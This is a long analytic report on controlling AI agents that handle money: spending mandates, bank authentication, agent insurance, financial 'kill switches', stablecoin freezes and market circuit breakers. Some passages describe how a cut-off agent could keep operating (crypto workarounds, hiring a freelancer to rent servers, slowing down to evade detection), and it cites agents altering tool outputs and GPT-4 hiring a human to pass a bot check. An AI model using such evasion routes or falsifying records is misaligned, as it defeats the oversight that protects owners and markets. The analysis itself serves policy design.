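The check runs on the ledger, so an agent can't use persuasion to bypass it. But the design protects only money that has to pass through the contract. An agent that can also send stablecoins directly from another wallet can avoid the check. If the contract doesn't add up separate payments, a buyer could also avoid providing evidence by repeatedly sending amounts just below the level that requires it.

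See, of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and Tan, of another Singaporean government agency, wrote the paper in a personal capacity. It shows that the parts fit together but doesn't measure error rates. The rules it tests protect the authorities' interests more than the café owner's. The design is modular, so a $100 cap or a list of roasters could presumably be added as further checks.

### Money lost and agents in bank accounts

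Agents have already lost or misdirected sums much larger than the café's. In the best-known cases, the crypto agents Bankrbot and Lobstar Wilde reportedly lost about $150,000 and $450,000. The exact amounts are uncertain because reports of crypto losses usually multiply the number of tokens by the market price, and selling that many tokens at once would often bring in much less.

At $500 a day, it would take 300 days to lose $150,000 and 900 days to lose $450,000. Simple limits would have prevented the losses. But people give agents large crypto balances to trade with, and a trader restricted to $500 a day is not much use. For such agents, a recipient list and a rule like Ghosh's might be more practical than a low cap, because they restrict where the money can go and how much can leave without a return, while still allowing large trades.

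A bank may not know that an agent is using an ordinary account. The banks that reported such agents to Fed Governor Barr could not verify "authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions", according to his November speech, quoted in WCBM's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026).

An AI agent's request to move money can go wrong in three separate ways. The software might claim to be a well-known assistant but be something else. It might be the real assistant, acting for someone who never got the customer's permission. Or it might start moving the customer's savings when the customer had asked it only to compare savings rates. In all three cases, the bank might see the right password and an ordinary request for a transfer.

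Fraud checks are of limited help here. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A bank might use typing speed, the device or the time of day to tell a customer from a thief. A legitimate agent can fail these checks, but relaxing them for agents may also make it easier for thieves to pass.

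Barr proposed four safeguards. The first is strict authentication, which would help the bank identify the agent it is dealing with. The second is "explicit consent verification for specific actions", so that permission to read a balance would not count as permission to make a transfer. The third is technical controls on what an agent can do, which would include the limits in the café's mandate. The fourth is a combination of rules-based and values-based constraints.

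The fourth safeguard is less dependable, at least where the constraints are part of the agent. A model trained to respect its user's wishes will probably cause fewer problems, but outsiders cannot be sure it will respect them in an unfamiliar situation. The technical controls are for cases where it does not. According to Infobae, Barr said the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues on the Federal Reserve Board, so the list has no legal force.

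Asking for consent to every action would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The café owner's agent might make 150 payments in 30 days. If she had to approve each one, she would soon do it without looking, and a wrong payment would go through with her explicit consent. It makes more sense to ask her about unusual payments, such as the first one to a new supplier, and let the mandate cover the rest.

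Consumers seem to want something similar. Biometric Update reports on a survey by Signicat, a company that sells digital identity services, in which only 14% of European consumers said they would let an AI system sign an application or contract, while 39% said that giving final approval themselves would make them more comfortable. The survey asked about financial applications more than everyday shopping, and Signicat has a commercial interest in the results. Trust Stamp, another identity company, offers a way to require the customer's approval even if the agent already has access to the account. The customer receives the transaction details on a phone and confirms them with a live selfie.

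Some banks would prefer to keep agents out of payments for now. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, argues that a single successful attack on an agent could empty the customer's account, and that models are not nearly resistant enough to such attacks. A daily limit enforced by the bank itself would cap that loss at one day's allowance. This seems to answer much of the institute's objection for small payments, but the bank would still need to establish whose agent it is.

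### Who pays when a limit fails?

Liability for an unwanted bank transfer is as unsettled as liability for a mistaken purchase. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some American financial institutions hold the customer responsible for having given the agent access. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary at the Treasury, declined to take a position when a senator asked her who should be liable. Who is liable affects how well the limits will work, because a bank has much less reason to check the café owner's mandate if it can hold her responsible.

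She may also recover little from the company that provides the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the café paid $20 a month under such terms, it could claim at most $240 of a $15,000 loss.

The paper proposes that the agent's provider make a precise promise, for example that the agent will never pay more than $100 at once or pay a merchant outside an approved list, and back it by depositing money in a smart contract in advance. Software around the agent records what it does. If the owner thinks the agent has broken the promise, she files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record. She receives a fixed payout if she is right, or if the provider fails to produce an intact record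 within three days.

The record has to come from outside the agent, for the same reason the limit does. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered the output they received from their tools. The proposed system therefore sends the owner a signed fingerprint of the record after every entry, so the owner can detect later changes.

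In tests on three existing sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the user's permission was somewhere in an ordinary conversation, where a program could not reliably find it. Detection rose to 79.8% when the software stored permissions and other relevant facts as structured data, which is easy to do with an amount and a merchant's name. The system also wrongly reported violations at a rate of about 7%. The tests covered many kinds of rule, including rules about deleting data and sending it to the wrong people, so the rates for spending limits alone might be different.

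Compensation of this kind would make a single failure easier to bear, but it is not designed for many failures at once. In one of the paper's examples, the provider holds a reserve of 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and each valid claim pays 0.1 ether. The reserve covers ten claims, and further claims have to wait until the provider adds money. If a faulty update made the same agent overspend for a thousand cafés on the same morning, 990 of them would have to wait for compensation from a company that might not have the money.

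## Can cutting off financial access serve as an off switch?

Compensation comes after the damage, and a spending limit lets a faulty agent carry on until it reaches the limit. A bank or card network could instead stop the agent from paying at all. Peter Denton, who works in payments at the Bank of England, argued for this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, published in September 2025. He wrote it for the Bank's staff blog, so the views are his own.

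### Denton's proposal

An agent may run on cloud servers in several countries, so there is often no single machine to unplug. But the agent needs money to hire people, rent more servers or advertise. Denton argues that money is a good point of control because an authority can count and cap payments, and because payments are concentrated in a few large institutions that can detect and refuse them. Governments already rely on these features to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. Withdrawing access to Visa, or to SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank transfers, could therefore act as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

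He suggests five measures but lists them in a single sentence, so the examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Measure | What it might mean for the café owner's agent |
|---|---|
| Registration of wallets that agents control | The provider records that an agent spends from the wallet and that the café owner answers for it |
| Managed software interfaces | The agent reaches the bank through a connection that the bank can slow down or close |
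| Caps and purpose restrictions | The wallet can pay food suppliers but cannot buy shares |
| Flagging of unusual activity | The bank holds the first payment abroad until an employee has looked at it |
| Powers prepared in advance to deny service | In an emergency, an authority can order all providers to refuse the agent's payments |

Together, these could create a two-tier financial system in which people keep their current access and agents have separate access with extra rules. If the authorities closed the agents' tier, the café owner could still pay the coffee roaster herself.

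Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling means making an existing AI model more capable without much extra computing power, for example by giving it tools. Access to money would be one such tool, and the authorities could take it away, or relax the rules if their fears turned out to be exaggerated.

The amount an agent spends is a poor guide to what it can do with the money, even though payments are easy to count. Korinek noted in 2025 that the price of using AI models was falling. If the price halved every year, an agent with a $100 cap could buy eight times as much AI work after three years. A cap meant to limit what an agent can do, and not only what its owner can lose, would have to keep shrinking.

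### Can a bank tell an agent from its owner?

Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. The card company presumably saw an ordinary grocery order from a genuine customer, so it could not have applied separate rules for agents.

Speed is one possible test for whether a user is an AI agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a service could monitor users more closely, or give them less access, if they act faster than people usually do. But an agent could slow down to avoid this, and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out tend to be unreliable.

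Even a good test would flag many people by mistake. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, 1% of them by agents. A test that detects 95% of agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of human logins would flag 95,000 agent logins and 99,000 human ones. More than half of the logins moved to the agents' tier would belong to people, whose access was supposed to stay the same.

It would be better if agents identified themselves. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each "instance" of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. The identifier could be linked to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when the law required.

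Account numbers are less useful than a shared identifier for cutting off an agent. An agent might pay from a card, a bank account and a stablecoin wallet, and each provider would see only the payments it handled. A shared identifier would let an investigator link those payments. It could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it had created, so that blocking the agent didn't leave the sub-agents spending. And it would let a bank block one faulty copy without blocking the many others built on the same model.

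A signing key like the café agent's can stay the same when the model behind it changes, so an identifier needs more than a key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that checks the operator's biometrics and produces a mathematical proof that the agent is running the registered code. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no technical standard yet covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

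An agent can steal an identifier or decline to show one. A bank cannot treat every customer without an identifier as an agent, because people don't have them either. Chan and colleagues therefore suggested giving agents a reason to identify themselves honestly. A service could offer agents a separate channel with simpler interfaces and higher request limits, and close that channel in an emergency while keeping the one for people open. They warned that this might be urgent, because agents that learn to use websites made for people have less need for a separate channel.

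Registration would probably work worst for fraudsters' agents and best for the treasury agents that could cause a bank run, because the latter's owners are legitimate companies with little reason to hide them. A register might give fraudsters false credibility if the checks were poor. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 finding that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

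### Are stablecoin issuers chokepoints?

Card networks and large banks clearly fit Denton's description of a few institutions that can see and refuse payments. Stablecoins fit it better than their reputation suggests, because the company behind Tether (USDT) can freeze the tokens at any address. After hackers attacked the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, the company said it had frozen more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. The company says it has frozen over $7 billion in total. Both figures are its own, and neither shows how much money escaped freezing.

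Half an hour is quick for a company, but an agent that moved its tokens once a second could make 1,800 transfers in that time. The issuer could still follow the tokens on the public ledger, but the agent might already have exchanged them for something the issuer doesn't control.

The US Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze, destroy or stop the transfer of its tokens, and does obey them. Exchanges and similar firms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the US unless that issuer can and will do the same. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury has proposed rules to implement this and is considering whether platforms should check a stablecoin's code for the freezing functions.

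An order to freeze tokens or accounts must specify them "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. A court could presumably freeze one agent's wallet. An order to freeze all AI agents would be much harder to justify unless a register listed their addresses, which is a good reason to create the register before a crisis.

The US law's identity checks also leave a gap. Issuers must verify their own account holders, but an agent that receives stablecoins from a customer doesn't need an account with the issuer. Writing wallet software that lets users hold their own keys does not by itself make a developer a regulated service provider. The issuer can freeze the tokens in such a wallet without knowing which person or agent controls it.

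### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash shows what happens when there is no company that can be ordered to cut off access. It is a mixer, a set of programs on a blockchain that pool many people's deposits and let each person withdraw to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

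The Tornado Cash cryptocurrency programs kept running under US sanctions. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or switch off the code. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency*). The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that programs nobody can own are not property. It also observed that, even under the sanctions, the North Korean users whom the government was targeting were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024).

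The US Department of the Treasury told the trial court in a *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and that the case was therefore moot. The Fifth Circuit's ruling may not protect many other services. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the groups behind many decentralised networks keep some control over them, so the court's reasoning would probably not apply to those networks.

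Prosecutors had more success against a person. A jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal money, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The jury did not reach a verdict on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

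Prosecuting developers may discourage others from building such software, but an agent could go on using what already exists. A stablecoin issuer could still freeze its own tokens inside a mixer, because the ability to freeze them is built into the token, not the mixer. That would also trap everyone else's money in the pool. It would not affect an agent that used ether, which has no issuer.

### How much do financial controls stop?

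Money-laundering controls have a poor record, judged by the money seized. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol later estimated that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Both figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminals earn.

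They also leave out the crimes that never happened because moving the money was too difficult or expensive. Denton argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect if it causes enough friction. This is a reasonable standard for reducing crime, but an off switch has to do more than make an agent's payments slower or more expensive.

Suppose banks and exchanges block 95% of a banned agent's attempts to open a new account. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

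1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An agent's attempts to open bank accounts might not be independent. If they shared an identifier or a device, banks could become more suspicious after the first failure. A low dollar limit on each new account would also help, because one success would then be worth only a few hundred dollars.

Tether's freezes of USDT tokens connected to Iran suggest that blocked users may just switch to other tokens. Tether's chief executive said that the freezes had cut Iran-linked volumes by 94% since 2023. CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* cites supporting data from the analysis firm TRM Labs, which show USDT's share of the volume in Iran-linked wallets falling from 67% in 2025 to 14% by August 2026. Other tokens' share therefore rose from 33% to 86%, which could have happened without any fall in total payments. The freezes may well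 have made USDT less useful to Iran, but the shares alone don't show that they stopped the trade.

### Two agents and two ways to keep going

Suppose an agent runs an online shop, pays $900 a month for servers by card, and starts to cheat customers. The bank can cancel the agent's card token in seconds, and the next payment will fail, but the agent may keep working. If the server company bills at the end of the month, it might not notice for weeks that the card no longer works. AI companies also sell prepaid credits for the use of their models, and Korinek describes these credits as an emerging parallel financial system. An agent that has $600 of credits and uses $20 a day could continue for 30 days without making a payment.

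Cutting off an agent's card quickly stops its spending but takes longer to stop the agent itself. The server company or the AI company could stop it sooner by closing the agent's account. Cutting off the card does little against an agent that causes harm without paying for anything, for example by breaking into other computers. It also works much better if the owner cooperates, because an owner who wants the agent to continue can give it another card. To prevent that, the bank would have to block the owner as well, or other card issuers would have to recognise the agent.

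Suppose an agent without a registered owner has earned $50,000 in USDC by selling data to other agents. It can do this because, as Gong notes, decentralised finance lets software-controlled addresses transact without the account opening and identity checks that a bank requires. USDC's issuer can freeze all $50,000 if investigators find the wallet in time, but only $5,000 if the agent has already exchanged the rest for ether.

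The agent then offers a freelancer $1,200 in ether to rent servers with the freelancer's own card. The card company sees a real person renting servers. When the freelancer sells the ether for dollars, the exchange also sees a real person with valid documents. Denton describes an early version of this from 2023, when GPT-4 hired a human through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out.

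Denton accepts that agents could use crypto to get around banks and card networks. But he argues that most hiring and purchasing still depends on the regulated system, so agents will need exchanges to convert crypto into ordinary money, and the authorities can watch those exchanges. He adds that even decentralised networks tend to develop large hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

Tether's freezes support the point about hubs. The point about conversion is weaker here because the freelancer, not the agent, uses the exchange to convert the money. The exchange could refuse the ether only if it knew the ether came from a banned agent.

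Denton's reply is stronger for large sums. To spend $10 million in payments of $1,200, the agent would need more than 8,000 such deals, and a single suspicious freelancer could report it. A law against knowingly working for a banned agent would discourage many others. His reply will be weaker if server companies, shops and landlords start to accept stablecoins directly, because fewer people will then need to convert them. He limits his claim to the present and says crypto's potential for decentralisation should not be dismissed.

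### What would a cut-off cost?

Denton presents withdrawal of access as reversible, but Tether has released only a small share of the USDT stablecoins it froze in two recent years. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports figures from the analysis firm BitOK. Of the $481.6 million of USDT frozen on the Ethereum blockchain in the year from May 2024, Tether later released 19%. Of the $403.2 million frozen in the following year, it released 1.2%.

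Most of these freezes may have been justified, but the figures suggest that an owner whose agent is wrongly frozen would not get the money back quickly. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner, but proving ownership can take months or years. According to COINTURK, Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20% in some cases. Other people may not notice the freeze. BitOK found that 463 wallets had received $65.7 million after Tether blacklisted them, so a café's customers might keep paying into a wallet that the café could no longer use.

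Registration would also record who owns each agent and what it buys. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could help attackers choose valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Keeping the names with an intermediary reduces the exposure but makes the intermediary a target.

The firms at the chokepoints would gain power too. Tether says it freezes Iran-linked addresses on average four weeks before the US Treasury names them. The speed is useful, but it leaves the decision to a private company for those four weeks. A payment company with its own shopping agent might be tempted to flag a competitor's agent as suspicious. A right of appeal to someone outside the company would help, as long as appeals were decided before the customer's next rent payment was due.

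The largest risk, which Denton does not discuss, comes from cutting off many agents at once. Suppose a faulty update affects the treasury agents of 50,000 companies, and an authority blocks them all at noon. If each agent was due to pay $200,000 in wages and bills that afternoon, $10 billion would fail to arrive, and some recipients would then miss their own payments. Agents with loans could not add collateral in time to avoid forced sales. Unlike a trading firm's kill switch, a payment block also leaves orders open on trading venues.

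A partial block would do less damage. The authority could stop new loans, purchases of assets and large transfers between banks, but let through wages, collateral and bills that a person had already approved. Banks would have to label these payments in advance, and a faulty agent might mislabel its own. Companies could make urgent payments by hand, since the two-tier system leaves people's access open, but a company that had replaced its treasury staff with an agent might have nobody who knew how to make them.

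## Can trading halts and kill switches stop agents from crashing a market?

Stock markets have their own controls for orders that a payment block does not stop. Regulators and exchanges wrote most of them after crashes that involved ordinary software, so there is a record of how the controls perform.

### From the broker's check to a closed market

When an AI agent sells a saver's American shares, the order has to go through a broker. The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the broker to check the order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. These limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the agent should have no way to raise them. The rule applies whether a person or a program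 chose the trade, and it was still listed in eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, in July 2026.

The rule mainly limits what the broker could lose. Customers who sell shares they have already paid for owe the broker almost nothing, so a credit limit would probably not stop 10,000 customers' agents from selling the same stock at once.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. It also requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

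If a faulty order gets through anyway, the firm can use its kill switch. Under the same regulation, a firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue, and must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each one. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Venues have kill switches too, and must be able to suspend a member's access and, in certain circumstances, cancel its open orders, according to the venue rules published by Better Regulation.

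Price bands apply to each company's shares separately, whoever is trading them. For large US companies, the band is usually 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. In the earlier example of a thin market, one round of selling took the price from $98 to $95. With an average of about $100, the band would block any trade below $95, and if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the shares would pause for five minutes. Without the band, the next round would have taken the price to $90.50.

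The last layer halts trading across the whole US stock market. Suppose the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 5,000 yesterday. A fall to 4,650 (7%) today halts trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall to 4,350 (13%). Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a fall to 4,000 (20%) at any time of day closes the market until the next trading day.

| Layer | What it stops | An agent trading US shares | An agent on a crypto exchange |
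|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | One order | Covered by the market access rule | Depends on the exchange |
| Kill switch | One firm's or algorithm's open orders | Depends on the broker and the venue | Depends on the exchange |
| Price band | One share, for everyone | Covered during regular hours | No common band |
| Market-wide halt | All shares, for everyone | Covered | Not covered |

The market access rule covers securities traded on an exchange or an alternative trading system. It would apply to an agent that bought shares in a bitcoin fund on a stock exchange, but generally not to one that bought bitcoin itself on a crypto exchange. The EU's crypto law requires trading platforms to be able to reject clearly erroneous orders, but it doesn't create a trading halt that covers all platforms.

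Even where price bands apply, they can miss a steady decline, because the band moves down with the share's recent average price. A share that lost 1% a minute would fall by 18% in 20 minutes while staying within 5% of that average.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* added US-style price bands, which pause trading, to its simulated market. A fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, although 400 agents had crashed the market in every run under all but one of the settings tested. In a crash that began for another reason, trading paused twice per run, but 400 agents using a DeepSeek model still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Fast rule-based controls and hard limits on the agents brought the fall back to 9.2%. Splitting the agents' sales into smaller orders only raised the number of agents needed for a crash, so capping order size would probably not be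 enough either.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, worries about Greek government debt had already pushed US share prices down when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, and the company was selling them to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the investigation by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The details below are from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

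The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm could sell another 90 contracts for every 1,000 that changed hands, so this trading made it sell faster even though hardly any new buyers had arrived. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many using programs and staff that took price into account.

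By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called stop logic, then paused trading for five seconds. It is meant to prevent stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, from triggering one another. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

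The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising rapidly. If the pause caused the recovery, it did so by giving buyers time to return, since the algorithm kept selling. Bargain hunters might have come back anyway after such a steep fall, and one event can't show whether the pause made the difference. But the regulators' staff credited the pause, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more often.

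In individual shares, other pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had trading programs that paused automatically after sudden price moves, so that employees could check for bad data or missed news. Some firms then offered to buy less, and a significant number left the market completely. These decisions were sensible for each firm, but together they left some shares with no real buyers. A few investors sold at one cent a share, to placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. The market-wide circuit breakers were never triggered, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades priced at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

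The same afternoon is therefore evidence for pausing everyone at once and against leaving each firm to shut off its own trading. The second lesson especially applies to agents, because a thousand agents that share a model might all stop buying in the same second.

Accounts differ on how much the large order mattered. CME Group (2010) replied that its controls had worked as designed, that sentiment was already poor, and that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. That percentage understates the order's importance, because much of the volume was fast traders selling the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last available contracts at each price before slower traders could. US authorities later also blamed fake orders by a London trader, Navinder Sarao.

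### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Unlike the order that started the Flash Crash, the millions of orders that Knight Capital sent on 1 August 2012 were unintended. Knight was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it came to send them.

A technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that activated the new software on the other seven activated this old code instead. The old code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the eighth server did not stop when an order was complete.

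After the market opened, 212 ordinary customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up having bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Several controls might have caught the error:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders | They came before the faulty server, and the customers' orders were fine |
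| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover these 212 orders |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It relied on people to notice, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about the old code, sent before the opening | Staff did not normally read such messages |

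Knight would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second at its average rate, and it went on to exceed the limit by a factor of more than 3,000. The market access rule already required automatic limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. The SEC's finding is more about Knight's failure to connect its controls than about a lack of rules.

Knight also lacked a procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well. A kill switch used in the first minute would have prevented most of the trades, but it could not have reversed those already made.

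Knight lost over $460 million. Finextra reports that investors rescued it from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor, Getco. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. Market-wide circuit breakers would have had little to respond to, since Knight was buying about as much as it sold. But in 37 of the stocks it traded, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

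If a firm's agent starts trading strangely, the fault could be even harder to diagnose than one in conventional trading software, because a language model has no single line of faulty code to remove. The firm would need to stop the agent before investigating, and someone would need the authority to do so without waiting for approval.

### Rushing to sell before the halt

The main objection to halts is that traders can anticipate them and sell early. For example, a fund might have to raise $10 million by the end of the day when the S&P 500 is already down 6%. Selling now instead of waiting would reduce its proceeds by about $60,000. If a halt stopped it from selling, it would miss a payment to a lender and lose $500,000. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 12%. Its sale lowers prices and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next fund a reason to sell too.

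The prospect of a trading halt can make traders sell early, which economists call the magnet effect. In a 1994 theoretical paper, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that this could raise volatility. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell some of them early because they fear being unable to sell during a halt, so the circuit breaker makes a halt more likely.

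China's stock market circuit breakers took effect on 4 January 2016. They paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell by 5% in the first quarter of an hour. After the pause, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the breakers that evening.

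The two thresholds were so close together that the first halt gave traders a reason to sell before the second. But traders also had other reasons to sell, because the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breakers.

The American record is better, though short. According to a later SEC order, exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the previous year's crash, and have changed the thresholds several times since. Before 2020, they had halted the market only on 27 October 1997, when trading paused for half an hour after the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points. Within 25 minutes of reopening, the index had fallen another 200 points and the market closed early. The second fall looks like a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt stops them.

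The other four halts came in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, all at the 7% level, as Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* notes. The index never reached the 13% threshold, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. A wider gap between the thresholds may have helped, but so did the Federal Reserve's large interventions in the same weeks.

### Crypto without a common halt

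On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff, and crypto prices collapsed within hours. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to around $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. It was the largest total on record, and CoinGlass thought the true figure was probably higher because Binance, the biggest exchange, did not publish every closure.

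AI agents did not cause this. Most of the traders had borrowed to increase their bets, and falling prices set off automatic sales, as in the crypto falls of 2021 and 2022. US stock exchanges were closed or closing for the weekend at the time.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. The dollar stablecoin USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at its own prices, so it liquidated some customers' positions because of a drop that happened only there. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. A price band based on prices from several exchanges might have prevented those liquidations.

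Pausing one exchange would have done little to help the wider market, because sellers could have gone to another. Pausing all of them would have given traders time to add collateral, but lenders would have had to wait while the collateral lost value. It would also have required agreement among exchanges in many countries, some of which have no effective regulator, and decentralised exchanges have no operator who could easily stop them.

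Several exchanges ran short of money to cover losing traders' debts, so they forcibly closed other customers' winning positions. A trader might have owned $1 million of a coin and held an equal bet against it as protection. Once the exchange closed that bet, the trader lost money if the coin's price fell further.

### A halt for faulty AI models

In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She left the question for the Bank of England's simulation work to explore and did not propose a design. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, so a guardrail for faulty models would duplicate them unless it also responded to something else.

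A usable trigger would have to rely on symptoms, because proof that a model is faulty would come too late. Knight could not find a fault in its own software in 45 minutes, and the official report on the Flash Crash took almost five months. An exchange might instead halt trading if, for example, a share fell by 4% in five minutes and agents using one model accounted for more than half of the net selling.

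Such a trigger would sometimes stop agents that were right to trade. If a company announced that its accounts were fraudulent, both good and bad agents would sell. The trigger would also miss cases where several different models respond in the same harmful way, and Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies make similar errors.

The example also assumes that the exchange can tell which orders come from agents. EU rules already require exchange members to mark orders generated by algorithms and to identify the algorithm. But the exchange cannot tell from a label such as "algorithm 17" whether the algorithm is a language model, or whether another firm's "algorithm 4" is the same one. US rules offer little help. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokers' self-regulator, refers to a requirement to register people who design or significantly change trading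 algorithms, but registering those people does not identify the models.

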